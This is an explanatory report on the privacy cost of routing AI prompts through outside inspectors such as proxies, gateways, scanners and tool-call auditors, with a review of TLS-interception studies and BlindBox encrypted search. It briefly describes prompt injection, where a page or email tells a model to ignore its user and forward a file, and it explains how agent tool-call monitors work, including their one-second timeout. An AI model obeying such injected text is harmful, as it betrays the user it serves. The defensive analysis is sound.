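# The privacy cost of monitoring AI traffic through external inspection services

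## How AI traffic reaches an outside inspector

AI traffic is the text, files and instructions that people and programs send to an AI model (the prompt) and what the model returns (the output). Companies whose staff use chatbots, and companies that build products on AI models, increasingly want this traffic checked for leaks, attacks and misuse. Many of them use an inspection service, a party other than the user and the model provider that checks prompts or outputs against a set of rules. Some lawmakers want to make such checks compulsory.

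An inspection service normally has to read a text to apply rules to it. One more party can then misuse the text, lose it or be ordered to hand it over. The loss of privacy depends on where along the traffic's path the inspector reads the text and what it keeps.

### What inspection is for

Employees put information into chatbots that their employers want to keep internal. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) notes that prompts routinely contain personal details, internal context and proprietary code, and occasionally a credential (a password, key or token that gives access to an account). Data loss prevention (DLP) means scanning outgoing content for such material to log, redact or block it. For example, Microsoft's compliance suite, Purview, can stop an employee from pasting credit card numbers into ChatGPT, or show a warning that the employee can override.

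The documents a model reads can also be dangerous. In an attack called prompt injection, a web page or an email contains text telling the model to do something like ignore its user and forward a file, and models sometimes comply. This matters most for agents, which are AI systems that can issue instructions, known as tool calls, to run a program, send a message or take another action. Microsoft (2026) argues that checking an agent when it is built is not enough, and that defenders need to examine each action before it runs. The tools for this are still uneven. Prompt Shield, Microsoft's network scanner for injection attacks, did not read attached files in its December 2025 preview and cut off any prompt after 10,000 characters.

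Employers may also inspect AI traffic to find out whether someone is using an AI tool to harass a colleague or steal trade secrets, and some have legal duties to keep records and produce them later. NIST's *Now Available*, a notice from the US standards agency about monitoring encrypted networks, lists intrusion detection, troubleshooting and fraud monitoring among the controls for which many enterprises rely on inspection.

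There is also a decent case for using an outside inspector. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares AI inspection with the rest of computer security, where specialist firms keep their detection up to date and learn from attacks across many customers. A small company would struggle to do that alone.

### What TLS protects and what it leaves open

AI services, like most of the web, use TLS, the protocol that encrypts a web connection and lets the client (a browser or an app) check which server it has reached. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) sets out the current standard. A connection opens with a handshake, in which the two sides exchange key material and compute the same secret keys. The server usually sends a certificate, which ties its name to a public key, and signs the handshake to prove it holds the matching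 private key. After the handshake, each side encrypts what it sends.

Rescorla expects a TLS connection to have three properties, even if an attacker has complete control of the network. The client knows which server is at the other end (authentication), nobody can alter the data without detection (integrity), and the data are "only visible to the endpoints", meaning the client and the server (confidentiality). TLS does not hide the length of a message, although either side can pad it, and the handshake normally reveals the name of the site. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, from the internet standards body IETF, describes an extension that hides the name.

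TLS protects AI traffic only between its endpoints. At each endpoint, the prompt exists as plaintext (readable content), either before encryption or after decryption. TLS does not restrict what the server's owner does with that plaintext. An inspector who wants it therefore has to become an endpoint, run inside one, or obtain a copy or the keys from one.

### Five positions for an inspector

A company network proxy is a middlebox, a device or program on the network path that reads, filters or changes traffic, and it becomes an endpoint without the AI provider's cooperation. When an employee's browser tries to reach a chatbot, the proxy answers in the chatbot's place with its own certificate, which the browser accepts because the company has already set the machine to trust the proxy. In this process, called TLS interception, the proxy decrypts the prompt, applies the company's rules and opens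 a second connection to the real server. According to Microsoft's *Verify Global Secure Access Readiness for AI Workloads*, every AI-specific control in its network security product requires TLS interception.

Many companies rent the proxy instead of running it themselves. Cloudflare, a US network company, operates one in its own data centers. According to Cloudflare's *TLS decryption*, the proxy decrypts and re-encrypts traffic only in memory. An employer that turns on decryption can review what its staff ask and the responses they get, according to *Monitor prompts and responses*. Cloudflare also offers an optional log of full prompts (Cloudflare, 2025), which it encrypts with a key from the customer so its own staff cannot read the stored copy. The employer and the AI provider therefore have access to the plaintext, as does the proxy's operator while the request passes through. If the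 employer runs the proxy on its own machines, no additional outside party has access.

An AI gateway, or router, receives requests for AI models and forwards them to one or more providers. It needs no stand-in certificate because the client connects to it deliberately, and often a developer only has to change one web address in a program's settings. The client's TLS connection ends at the gateway, which opens another to the provider. The gateway therefore holds the prompts, tool definitions and results, any credentials in the traffic, and the tool calls that come back (Xie, Wu and colleagues, *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, 2026). The client cannot tell whether it has received the provider's exact answer.

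Gateways are popular partly because they give a company a single bill and a single place to set spending limits. They also make people accountable. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Cloudflare had tied its gateway to its login system, so that the log of each request includes the user's verified identity. Before that, staff could share one key, and nobody could tell who had asked what. The change also turns anonymous logs of prompts into records of named people's work.

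With a separate scanning service, the application keeps its own connection to the AI provider and sends a copy of the prompt to the scanner, which returns a verdict or a version with the sensitive parts blanked out. A gateway can also call the scanner on the application's behalf. The scanner's operator reads whatever the application submits, but doesn't control the main connection and can change an answer only if the application allows it.

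A browser extension runs on the user's device and can read the prompt before the browser encrypts it and the answer after the browser decrypts it. The TLS connection stays intact but doesn't protect the text from the extension. Google's *Permissions requested by apps and extensions* warns that an extension with permission for all websites can read, request or modify data on every page the user visits, and gives a bank account as an example. Some extensions could do all their checking on the device, while others send the text to an employer or the extension's maker, so the extension's design determines whether anyone beyond the user and the AI provider gets the plaintext.

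An auditor of tool calls receives each action that an agent proposes, before it takes effect, and allows or blocks it. Customers of Copilot Studio, a product from Microsoft for building agents, can connect an outside auditor of their choice. Before each tool call the agent's software sends over

- the user's latest prompt and the recent chat history,
- the outputs of earlier tools,
- the identities of the user, the agent and the customer organisation,
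- the proposed call, with its inputs and the agent's reasoning for it.

The auditor's operator reads all of this. If the auditor returns no verdict within a second, the agent goes ahead. Customers cannot choose which data to share, since Microsoft describes the data sharing as "not customizable" and advises organisations to turn the feature on only if they are comfortable with it. The auditor may not need all the data. The one in CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* analyses only the tool's name and inputs, although it receives the prompt and the history with them.

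A good audit often needs context. Luo and colleagues imagine an office agent that may read internal price lists but may send a customer only the public version of a quotation. To judge whether an email breaks that rule, an auditor needs the user's instructions, the recipient, the text and its source. Luo and colleagues call the auditor's extra visibility "audit-induced privacy exposure".

### The lawyer's memo

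Suppose a lawyer wants a chatbot to summarise a memo from a client, a manufacturer that plans to buy a smaller rival. The memo names the rival and the highest price the client would pay.

If the lawyer uses the chatbot directly, the laptop encrypts the memo and the provider's server decrypts it, so only the lawyer and the provider hold the plaintext.

Now suppose the law firm sends its AI traffic through a gateway. The gateway decrypts the memo, passes a copy to an outside scanner, waits for approval, forwards the memo to the provider and writes the exchange to a log service run by yet another company. This set-up is ordinary. The logs described in Kong's *AI Gateway audit log reference*, for instance, include the text of both request and response, and customers can route them to external systems. Four TLS connections have replaced the original one, and although an eavesdropper on any of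 them would learn little beyond sizes, timings and server names, five parties now hold the memo.

| Party | What it holds | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | The memo and the summary | The planned purchase, as before |
| Gateway operator | The memo, the summary, the lawyer's identity and the firm's credentials | The purchase, who is working on it, and the firm's traffic with every AI provider behind the gateway |
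| Scanning service | The memo and the verdict on it | The purchase, along with a label that marks the memo as sensitive |
| Log service | Stored prompts and answers, with times and users | The purchase, and the firm's other client matters as far back as the log goes |
| AI provider | The memo and the summary | The purchase, and whatever else the firm has sent to that provider |

The firm can reduce the number of parties that hold the memo. According to Cloudflare's *Logging*, request logs are on by default, but a customer can turn them off or keep the token counts and costs without the text. If the log omits the text, four parties hold the memo. Inspection can also keep the memo from the AI provider if the scanner flags it and the gateway blocks the request. The gateway and the scanner will still have read the memo, but blocking it helps a firm that trusts its security suppliers more than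 it trusts the provider.

### Why AI traffic reveals so much

Prompts gather an unusual amount of sensitive information in one place, though ordinary web traffic also contains secrets such as bank balances and private email. A lawyer who types a few words into a search engine may give a chatbot the whole memo and the reason for asking. Agyemang and colleagues distinguish five kinds of sensitive content in prompts: details that identify people, details that identify organisations, secrets such as passwords and keys, proprietary code and prose, and the record of what the user is asking about and for which project.

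Chat applications commonly send the earlier messages along with each new one to give the model context. The gateway described in MintMCP's *Data Retention and Permissions* stores the full chat history leading up to every request and keeps it for seven days by default. Someone who obtains one log entry from the end of a long conversation may therefore have the whole conversation.

Agents add material to the traffic that no person typed. A coding agent opens files, runs commands and sends the results to the model, so source code and credentials can enter the traffic without the developer noticing. Xie and colleagues stress that the agent's tool calls also run with the developer's permissions on the machine. A party that can change those calls can therefore act on the machine as well as read the traffic.

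### Four kinds of harm

The most direct privacy risk is misuse by the operator. The inspection service or one of its employees can read, sell or otherwise exploit text that the customer sent for checking. An operator that sits in the traffic's path can also alter the traffic. For example, a router can rewrite a tool call before the client receives it, and researchers have documented abuse by real routers. A contract can forbid this, but the customer has few ways to notice a violation.

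A breach can expose data even when the operator is honest. How much an intruder can steal from storage depends largely on retention, meaning how long a service keeps content or records about it. A scanner that discards each prompt after checking it leaves little in storage to steal, although an intruder in the running system can still copy whatever passes through. Gateways also hold credentials, so an intruder may gain access to other accounts.

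Compelled disclosure happens when a court or an authority orders a party to hand over what it holds. Each extra copy gives them another place to send an order, possibly under another country's law, since outside auditors for Copilot Studio may store data beyond the customer's region. Some products are designed to make retrieval easy. Purview can store prompts and responses in the user's mailbox, where the company's investigators can search them, protect them from deletion and export them as evidence. A company with a duty to produce records needs these functions, but its opponents in a lawsuit may also benefit from the archive.

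TLS interception in particular weakens the user's connection. The browser can check only the proxy's certificate, so the user depends on the proxy to confirm that the real server is genuine and to encrypt the second connection properly. The US National Security Agency issued an advisory about the risks, and CISA's *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019) passed it on to administrators. Product manuals document some of the weaknesses. Cloudflare's proxy accepts connections from users over TLS 1.1, which the 2026 standard forbids. It also cannot inspect sites that use Encrypted Client Hello, so Cloudflare suggests turning that protection off in users' browsers. Other weaknesses come from faults in the proxy's software, and researchers tested products for such faults in 2017 and 2018.

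## Intercepted web connections: what the 2017 and 2018 tests found

Employers were intercepting web traffic long before they had AI traffic to inspect. Two groups of researchers, who published in 2017 and 2018, tested how the interception equipment affected the security of connections. Both found that most products weakened connections, some of them badly. The products and the TLS standard have changed since then, so the figures are out of date, but today's proxies still work the same way.

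### How a proxy stands in for the real site

A browser decides whether to trust a website by checking who signed its certificate. Every computer has a trust store, which lists the root certificates of certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites. The browser accepts a site's certificate if the chain of signatures leads back to a root in the trust store.

No certificate authority should give a company's proxy a certificate for somebody else's website, so the company's administrator adds the proxy's own root certificate to the trust store of every staff machine. Antivirus programs that intercept traffic add their own root during installation. Bursztein, one of the researchers behind the 2017 tests, explains in *Understanding the prevalence of web traffic interception* that any root in the store can certify any website. When an employee's browser requests a site, the proxy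 creates a substitute certificate in the site's name and signs it with its own root's key. The browser finds that root in its trust store and connects to the proxy without a warning.

The employee is unlikely to notice the substitution unless they open the certificate and check who signed it. Key pinning, a feature that let a site tell browsers to accept only one particular key, didn't prevent the substitution because browsers skipped the pinning check for roots that an administrator had installed. *Browser Security Posture Analysis* (2025), which describes a tool for checking browsers, warns that a proxy may also interfere with security tests by replacing the bad certificate on a test site with one that the browser trusts.

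*HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, a 2017 alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA about HTTPS (web traffic carried over TLS), points out that the browser can verify only its connection to the proxy, not the real site. That connection may be excellent even if the proxy uses a broken cipher on the other side or sends the data to an impostor. Security beyond the proxy therefore depends on the proxy's TLS software, which tends to be worse maintained than a browser. Bursztein notes that interception products lack browsers' automatic updates, so fixes are less likely to reach users.

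### How a website can detect interception

Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, found a way for websites to detect the proxy. The first message of a TLS handshake, the Client Hello, lists the ciphers and other options that the sender supports, and each browser family produces a characteristic list. Once the connection is open, the browser also sends its name and version in the web request's User-Agent header. Most proxies pass on this header but write the Client Hello with their own TLS software. If the header names Chrome but Chrome could not have produced the Client Hello, something has probably intercepted the connection.

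No major browser had ever supported a TLS option called Heartbeat, yet 82% of the intercepted connections offered it. The researchers also recorded the Client Hello, the first message a client sends to set up a TLS connection, from 104 interception products. Apart from eight unwanted programs built from the same toolkit, no two products sent the same Client Hello, so the researchers could often identify which product had intercepted a connection.

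The method misses a proxy that copies the browser's settings exactly, and it can mistake a bot that reports a false browser name for a user whose connection is being intercepted.

The team applied the method to 7.75 billion handshakes from three places:

- **Firefox's update servers.** Over twelve days in February 2016, 4.0% of connections were intercepted. This was the cleanest of the three samples, since hardly anything except Firefox contacts those servers. Firefox also has its own trust store, so some antivirus products and employers leave it alone. Almost half of the interception came from Android software, mostly on mobile carriers' networks.
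- **A group of popular e-commerce sites.** The rate was 6.2% over two weeks in August and September 2015, across all browsers. Where the researchers could identify the product, 58% of the interception came from antivirus software, 35% from corporate proxies and only 1% from malware.
- **Cloudflare's network.** The first count, from a sample taken in May 2016, was 31%. The researchers blamed much of this on bots with false browser names. They narrowed the sample to large US networks that mainly serve end users, which gave 10.9%.

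Durumeric and colleagues estimated that 5–10% of all HTTPS connections were intercepted, but advised caution about their exact numbers, especially those from Cloudflare. Two earlier studies, which used different methods, had found 0.2% and 0.4%.

### How secure the intercepted connections were

The team then graded the connections. An A meant the connection was as good as a modern browser's. A B meant some settings were less than ideal but no known attack worked, and a C meant the connection was vulnerable to a known attack. An F meant an attacker on the network could intercept and decrypt the connection, for instance because the product never checked certificates or offered ciphers that had been broken for years. The team compared each intercepted connection's grade with the one the user's own browser would have earned.

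| Where the connections were seen | Share intercepted | Of those, less secure | Of those, severely broken (F) | Of those, more secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| E-commerce sites | 6.2% | 26.5% | 17.7% | 4.1% |
| Cloudflare (US networks) | 10.9% | 45.3% | 16.0% | 14.0% |

Interception did help some people with old browsers. Much of the improvement on Cloudflare came from a change in standards. By 2016 the researchers counted the old cipher RC4 as unsafe, and some proxies replaced it with a better one.

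Company middleboxes did worse than antivirus software. Some of them reveal their presence by adding a line to each web request. Among the e-commerce connections with such a line, 62% were less secure than the browser's own connection would have been, and 58% were severely broken. These figures rest on a fairly small group, since only 14% of the suspicious handshakes on the e-commerce sites carried such a line.

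The Firefox data supported the same conclusion, though. The researchers looked at 25 large networks with high interception rates and one dominant product. Most of these networks belonged to financial firms, government agencies and educational institutions. Interception had made security worse on 24 of them.

"Severely broken" describes an opportunity for an attacker. The study measured handshakes and did not look for anyone who had exploited them.

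To find out why the results were so poor, the team tested the products with their default settings. Eleven of the twelve corporate middleboxes weakened the connection, five of them severely. The only one to earn an A, Blue Coat's ProxySG, copied the browser's list of ciphers. Of 20 products that run on the user's device, such as antivirus and parental-control programs, 18 reduced security and ten introduced severe weaknesses.

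Even an A grade overstated a product's security, because none of the tested products did the extra checks that browsers do outside TLS itself, such as consulting built-in lists of revoked certificates.

Some manufacturers had written their own TLS code and made serious mistakes, while others shipped libraries years out of date. Configuration was often difficult. Cisco's device, for example, let administrators enter the permitted ciphers in an undocumented text box, with no list to choose from. Durumeric and colleagues urged antivirus makers to reconsider whether to intercept connections at all, because antivirus software can already read the files and browser memory on the user's machine.

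### Thirteen appliances in the laboratory

In *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances*, Waked, Mannan and Youssef (2018) thought earlier work on company equipment had covered only the basics. One flawed appliance can expose hundreds of employees, while flawed antivirus software exposes the users of one computer. Between July 2017 and March 2018, they tested 17 versions of 13 appliances, from free software to expensive products for large enterprises.

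The set-up had three virtual machines: an ordinary Windows computer, the appliance being tested, and a web server that the researchers controlled. The server presented faulty certificates one at a time, including some that had expired, named the wrong site or came from an unknown issuer. The researchers had first confirmed that Firefox rejected all of them. At worst, the appliance accepted a faulty certificate and gave the browser a valid one in its place, so the browser could not detect the problem. The researchers ran 32 certificate tests and also examined each appliance's ciphers, its trusted roots and how it stored its private key.

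Four appliances, from WebTitan, UserGate, Comodo and Endian, did not check certificates at all by default. An attacker between one of these appliances and the internet could have posed as any website to everyone behind the appliance. The Endian appliance started checking certificates after the researchers cleared a box in its settings. Comodo's had a similar box, but clearing it made no difference. The UserGate appliance turned interception on automatically after installation, so its customers were exposed from the start.

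Three appliances, from Trend Micro, McAfee and Cacheguard, each came with a pregenerated root key that was identical in every copy of that product. Someone with their own copy could obtain the key and impersonate websites to any other customer who had not replaced it. A note in McAfee's certificate recommended that customers replace it, but no warning appeared during installation. Cacheguard's manual wrongly stated that installation created a new key.

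Eleven appliances accepted certificates signed with MD5, an algorithm so weak that researchers had used it to create a rogue certificate authority in 2008.

Ten of the appliances always used TLS 1.2 for the connection to the browser, even if the connection to the website used an older version, so neither the browser nor its user could detect the weaker connection. Six appliances stored the private key unencrypted in a file that any account on the appliance could read. Anyone who copied that key could impersonate websites to staff whose machines trusted it.

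Both teams tested the products on their default settings, and a skilled administrator could have made many of them safer. Durumeric and colleagues did not think administrators were doing this, and the poor grades that real company traffic received support their view.

### What the vendors fixed

Durumeric and colleagues reported the flaws to manufacturers in August 2016. Avast had removed broken ciphers from its Mac products that July, Fortinet fixed a known weakness in September, and Qustodio released a patch in October. A10 had introduced a set-up wizard that recommended better ciphers. Many other companies never replied. One company refused to accept a report without a product serial number, and several answered that secure configuration was the customer's responsibility.

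The 2018 tests included some of the same products and found mixed progress. Microsoft's gateway, which had not checked certificates in 2016, now checked them. Cisco had dropped its worst ciphers, but its newest version accepted some expired certificates that the previous one had blocked. WebTitan had fixed one vulnerability but begun to accept SSL 3.0, an obsolete predecessor of TLS. Untangle had told the first team that it had already fixed its problems, but the second team found that although RC4 was gone, other weak ciphers remained. Waked and colleagues concluded that telling vendors about problems had achieved little. Netgate, which makes pfSense, told them that it opposed TLS interception on principle but included it because customers kept asking for it.

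Some vendors now seem to respond faster. NSS Labs' *When Firewalls Fail Gracefully* describes a 2025 round of firewall tests covering TLS handling among many other things. Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet confirmed patches within days of publication.

Interception has remained common. Fisher and Valenta repeated the Cloudflare measurement in March 2019 (*Monsters in the Middleboxes*) and found a rate of 11.3%, or 18.6% counting only requests from browsers they could recognise. They concluded that little had changed in two years. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure of 10.9% covered only large US networks.

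Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Inside Certificate Chains Beyond Public Issuers*, studied a year of traffic from a US university, recorded in 2020 and 2021. They compared the certificates on the network with public logs of genuine ones and found 42.75 million intercepted connections and 80 organisations whose certificates were used to intercept them. Security and network vendors accounted for about 95% of those connections. The rest involved employers, schools, banks and government departments.

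Neither of these later studies graded the connections, so we can't tell from them whether the typical proxy has become safer. *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (2026) still cites the 2017 estimate that 4–10% of connections are intercepted.

### What TLS 1.3 changed

TLS 1.3 removed RC4 and the other broken ciphers behind many of the bad grades, so a proxy that uses it to connect to a website cannot repeat those failures. The proxy could still fail to check the website's certificate, or fall back to TLS 1.2 for a site that has not upgraded. According to Bursztein, middleboxes contributed to the delayed release of TLS 1.3 in browsers.

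TLS 1.3 had a larger effect on passive decryption, another way to inspect traffic. With a common form of TLS 1.2, a company could give a monitoring device its server's private key, and the device could decrypt copies of the traffic without taking part in the connection. TLS 1.3 uses fresh keys for each connection, so someone who steals the server's long-term key cannot decrypt old recordings. This property, called forward secrecy, protects privacy but also prevents the company's monitoring device from decrypting traffic this way. In a draft NIST guide, *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*, Souppaya, Wells and colleagues (2025) wrote that this left companies to choose between staying on TLS 1.2 and finding another way to see their internal traffic.

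NIST's final guide, published in September 2025, reported that companies can adopt TLS 1.3 and keep the visibility they need. Its demonstrations cover traffic to servers in a company's own data centers. An employee's conversation with an outside chatbot is different because the company doesn't control the provider's server. Cisco's firewall presentation (2024) lists two ways to decrypt a connection: controlling the trust store on the user's device or knowing the server's private key. An employer can normally use only the first with an outside AI service.

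TLS 1.3 still allows interception with an installed root certificate, but it leaves less time to decide whether to intercept. Cisco's presentation describes the Client Hello as the only point at which the firewall can intercept the connection. Little information is available at that point except the site's name. An employer who wants to avoid decrypting staff visits to a bank or a clinic needs that name. Encrypted Client Hello, a privacy feature, hides the name and could therefore lead the employer to decrypt more.

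### Official guidance and the case for inspection

In its alert, CISA asks organisations to weigh the pros and cons before intercepting connections, but does not tell them to stop. It also asks them to make sure that the product checks certificates properly and passes any warnings on to the user. It suggests a simple test using badssl.com, a public website that has pages with deliberately faulty certificates. If a browser refuses one of these pages over a direct connection, it should also refuse it through the proxy. This test would have exposed the appliances that did not check certificates. According to CISA, the National Security Agency's 2019 advisory also covers ways to reduce the risks.

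When NIST invited comments on its draft in 2024, John Preuß Mattsson replied on the mailing list of the group that maintains TLS that any visibility into traffic should come from the endpoints rather than the network. He also said that access should be authenticated and the accessible data kept to a minimum.

Companies have a serious reason to inspect encrypted traffic. Malware arrives over HTTPS and contacts its controllers over HTTPS, and a thief can send stolen files out the same way. Without decryption, a company's network equipment can detect little more than which site a machine contacted and how much data it sent. Fisher and Valenta, who worry about the risks, still count data loss prevention and malware detection among the legitimate reasons to intercept. NIST notes that finance and health care firms must monitor incoming data for attacks. In the 2025 tests, NSS Labs found that most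 of the seven firewalls blocked the majority of the exploits and malware, although a few struggled with attacks disguised to get past them.

The 2017 and 2018 studies did not count the attacks that the products stopped, so they don't show whether a company was safer with a weak proxy or with none. They do show that much of the damage was avoidable. At the conference where they presented their results, Durumeric and colleagues said that interception carries no inherent security risk if the product's handshakes are good. Waked and colleagues are more concerned, because even a flawless proxy adds a TLS client and a server that someone could attack. I think both are right, but a company that needs to inspect traffic can do far more about bad handshakes than about the added client and server.

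### What carries over to AI traffic

A proxy that inspects chatbot traffic must check the AI provider's certificate on the employee's behalf, and an AI gateway must do the same for its outgoing connection. If either fails to, an impostor could collect prompts and credentials and send back its own answers. CISA's advice to test the product before trusting it applies to both.

The failure rates don't carry over to today's external inspection services, because they describe products and TLS versions from about a decade ago, and mostly equipment that customers ran themselves. Durumeric and colleagues tried to test the cloud proxy from Zscaler, a large security company, but could not get a trial. They would have given it a B at best, based on traffic that appeared to come from it, but they left it out of the results. They gave one other cloud service, Forcepoint's, a C. The tests therefore covered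 very few of the rented proxies that put an outside company in a position to read prompts.

Both studies also graded only the connections. They did not examine whether the operator logged what it decrypted, which of its staff could read the logs, or how long it kept them. A proxy could earn an A even if its operator stored every prompt for years. If the lawyer's memo passes through a proxy with perfect TLS, outsiders on the network can't read the highest price the client would pay, but the proxy's operator still can. To prevent that, the operator would have to inspect the memo without decrypting it.

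## Searching encrypted traffic: BlindBox and its successors

Searchable encryption lets a party test whether chosen strings occur in encrypted data without decrypting it. *BlindBox* (Sherry, Lan and colleagues, 2015) adapted it to network connections to replace the interception proxies that decrypt everything. A middlebox could then search traffic for signs of an attack or a leak without being able to read the rest. Other researchers have since made the method much faster and repaired several security flaws, but most of these systems still search for fixed strings. They can find a client's name in a prompt but can't recognise an attempt to manipulate a model.

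Many people would probably welcome such a compromise. *Pine* (Ning, Huang and colleagues, 2020) cites a US survey in which more than 70% of participants worried that hackers or governments could exploit inspection proxies, and almost half thought inspection invaded their privacy. Participants generally accepted security inspection by an employer or university, but they wanted assurance that nobody would use the equipment for anything else.

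### Who takes part in BlindBox

BlindBox has four parties. The sender and the receiver are the two ends of a connection, and the middlebox sits between them. The rule author, typically a security company such as McAfee, writes the list of strings that the middlebox searches for. When someone sends a prompt to a chatbot, the browser is the sender and the AI provider is the receiver. They swap roles for the answer.

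Sherry and colleagues give the example of a student whose university checks all dormitory traffic for malware. She wants the protection, but she doesn't want a stranger with access to the middlebox to read her private messages. Since she trusts McAfee, she installs software that lets the middlebox search her traffic only for McAfee's strings.

The middlebox's operator may see the rules but must not be able to read traffic that matches none of them. The sender and receiver must not see the rules, because attackers could use them to avoid detection and because many security companies make their living from rule lists that competitors can't copy.

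BlindBox's design assumes a semi-honest middlebox, which follows the protocol while its operator tries to learn what it can from the data. It also assumes that at least one end of the connection is honest, because two dishonest ends could agree on their own secret key and encrypt their messages before BlindBox handled them.

### From prompt to encrypted tokens

The sender first cuts the text into short overlapping pieces, or tokens. (These are unrelated to the tokens that language models process.) Sherry and colleagues used eight-byte tokens, with a new one starting at every byte. A character of plain English takes one byte, so "takeover bid" gives five tokens: "takeover", "akeover ", "keover b", "eover bi" and "over bid".

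Because a token starts at every position, the middlebox can find a string wherever it occurs. It splits a string longer than eight bytes into eight-byte pieces and looks for each one. It cannot find a string shorter than eight bytes, such as "merger", with this method.

Suppose the lawyer's memo makes a prompt of 2,000 characters. The last eight-character token starts at character 1,993, so there are 1,993 tokens. Each encrypted token is five bytes, so the browser sends 1,993 × 5 = 9,965 bytes of tokens on top of the roughly 2,000 bytes of the encrypted prompt. Ten kilobytes is trivial, but chat applications resend earlier messages with each request, so once a conversation had reached 200,000 characters, every request would carry almost a megabyte of tokens.

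Sherry and colleagues reduced the extra traffic with a variant that makes tokens only where a search string is likely to start or end, such as at spaces and punctuation. In recorded traffic from a student hacking contest, the variant still found 97.1% of the attack strings and 99% of the attacks that ordinary inspection would have found. Across 50 popular websites, it cut the extra traffic for a typical page from about four times the page's original size to two and a half times. Images and video need no tokens, which reduces the extra traffic for web pages more than it would for prompts.

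The sender then encrypts the tokens. During the TLS handshake, the sender and receiver agree on a secret, from which they derive the normal TLS key, a separate key *k* for the tokens and a shared source of random numbers. Encrypting each token with *k* using AES, a standard cipher, would be simplest, but identical tokens would then look identical when encrypted, and the middlebox's operator could count how often each one appeared and guess the common words.

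BlindBox's own scheme, DPIEnc, avoids this with two rounds of AES. If AES(*key*, *message*) stands for one encryption, the sender computes the following for each token *t*:

- *x* = AES(*k*, *t*)
- encrypted token = AES(*x*, *salt*) mod 2^40

The salt is a number that changes each time the same token appears, so repeated tokens look different once encrypted. The last step keeps only 40 bits, or five bytes, of the result. Nobody can decrypt a token from those bits, but the receiver doesn't need to, because the full text arrives over TLS as usual.

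A middlebox that holds AES(*k*, *r*) for a search string *r* can do the second round itself and compare the result with the passing tokens. To a middlebox without that value, the tokens look random. Shortening the result allows accidental matches, but with 10,000 search strings, only about one in 55,000 prompts of 2,000 characters would contain one.

### How the middlebox gets the rules

The middlebox needs its search strings encrypted with *k*, but it must not learn *k*, and the sender and receiver, who have *k*, must not see the strings. BlindBox solves this with a garbled circuit, a scrambled program that someone else can run once, on one input, without learning the secrets inside it.

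1. The rule author signs each string and gives the strings and signatures to the middlebox.
2. For each string, the sender and the receiver both build a garbled circuit with *k* hidden inside. They use the same random numbers, so their circuits should be identical.
3. The middlebox compares the two circuits. A difference means that one end of the connection has cheated.
4. The middlebox obtains a coded form of its string that works with the circuit. It does this through oblivious transfer, a procedure in which one side picks items from the other without revealing which ones it picked.
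5. The middlebox runs the circuit, which checks the rule author's signature and, if it is valid, outputs AES(*k*, *r*).

The signature check protects privacy by stopping the middlebox's operator from making up search strings to gradually discover the content of the traffic.

Each circuit works safely only once, so every new connection needs a new circuit for every string. According to Sherry and colleagues, sending one circuit takes 599 kilobytes. For 10,000 strings, each end of the connection must send about six gigabytes before any user data can be sent. Setup took 650 milliseconds with 10 strings, 1.6 seconds with 100, 9.5 seconds with 1,000, and 97 seconds with about 10,000, which is typical of a list of 3,000 intrusion detection rules. An ordinary HTTPS connection took 73 milliseconds to set up.

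BlindBox therefore suits long-lived connections or short lists of strings. A law firm that wanted to search prompts for a hundred client names could perhaps accept a 1.6-second wait at the start of the day.

### Detection and the receiver's check

For each string, the middlebox keeps one value, the encrypted token that the string's next appearance would produce. It can compute this value because the sender announces a starting salt and adds one each time the same token recurs. If the text contains the tokens A, B and A again, the sender encrypts the first A and the B with the starting salt, and the second A with the starting salt plus one.

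The middlebox arranges its values in a search tree and looks up each token that arrives. After a match, it replaces the value for that string with the next one in the series. The lookup time per token grows only with the logarithm of the number of strings, as it does when a middlebox searches readable text.

This made BlindBox much faster. It took 33 microseconds to check one packet (a unit of network traffic, here 1,500 bytes) against 3,000 rules. An older form of searchable encryption took 157 milliseconds, and functional encryption, a more general technique, would have needed 5.7 days.

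BlindBox inspected up to 186 megabits per second on one processor core. In a direct comparison, it processed 166 megabits per second, while Snort, a widely used intrusion detection program that reads unencrypted traffic, processed 85. BlindBox used faster software to capture packets and left the slowest kinds of analysis to another machine, so Sherry and colleagues don't claim that encrypted search is inherently faster.

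The sender does more of the extra computation. Encrypting a packet took about 30 times as long as with ordinary HTTPS. Over a typical home connection, web pages took up to twice as long to load. On a much faster link, they took up to 16 times as long because the sender's processor could not keep up.

The receiver decrypts the text, produces its own tokens from it and compares them with those that came through the middlebox. If they differ, the sender submitted false tokens to get past the search. Sherry and colleagues argue that this is enough to stop attacks on web software, because the receiver can compare the tokens before it acts on the text.

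The check would do less to stop a deliberate leak to a chatbot, because the AI provider already has the prompt by the time it discovers that the employee's tokens were false. Sherry and colleagues accept a similar limit, since commercial leak detectors mainly aim to catch accidents, such as an employee attaching the wrong file to an email.

### A match that unlocks the text

Many real rules need more than one fixed string. Some look for several strings at particular positions, and BlindBox can handle these by checking where each match occurs. Others use regular expressions, which describe a pattern such as "any sixteen digits", or run a small program on the text. BlindBox can't do either on encrypted tokens.

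For checks that need readable text, BlindBox has a separate mode that Sherry and colleagues call probable cause privacy, after the standard in US criminal law. If a suspicious string occurs in the traffic, the middlebox gets the key to the connection, decrypts the traffic and runs those checks. Otherwise, it cannot decrypt anything.

To make this work, the sender adds a second value to each token, AES(*x*, *salt* + 1) ⊕ *K*, where *K* is the connection's TLS key. The ⊕ operation combines two numbers bit by bit, and anyone who has the result and one of the numbers can recover the other. After a match, the middlebox has *x*, so it can compute the AES value and recover *K*. The sender uses even salts for detection and odd salts for hiding the key, because if the same salt served both purposes, an eavesdropper could cancel out the AES value and recover *K* without a match.

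The table shows the share of rules that each version could support in six public and commercial collections.

| Collection | One string per rule | Several strings with positions | Decryption after a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document watermarks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Parental filtering | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Snort Community | 3% | 67% | 100% |
| Snort Emerging Threats | 1.6% | 42% | 100% |
| McAfee Stonesoft | 5% | 40% | 100% |
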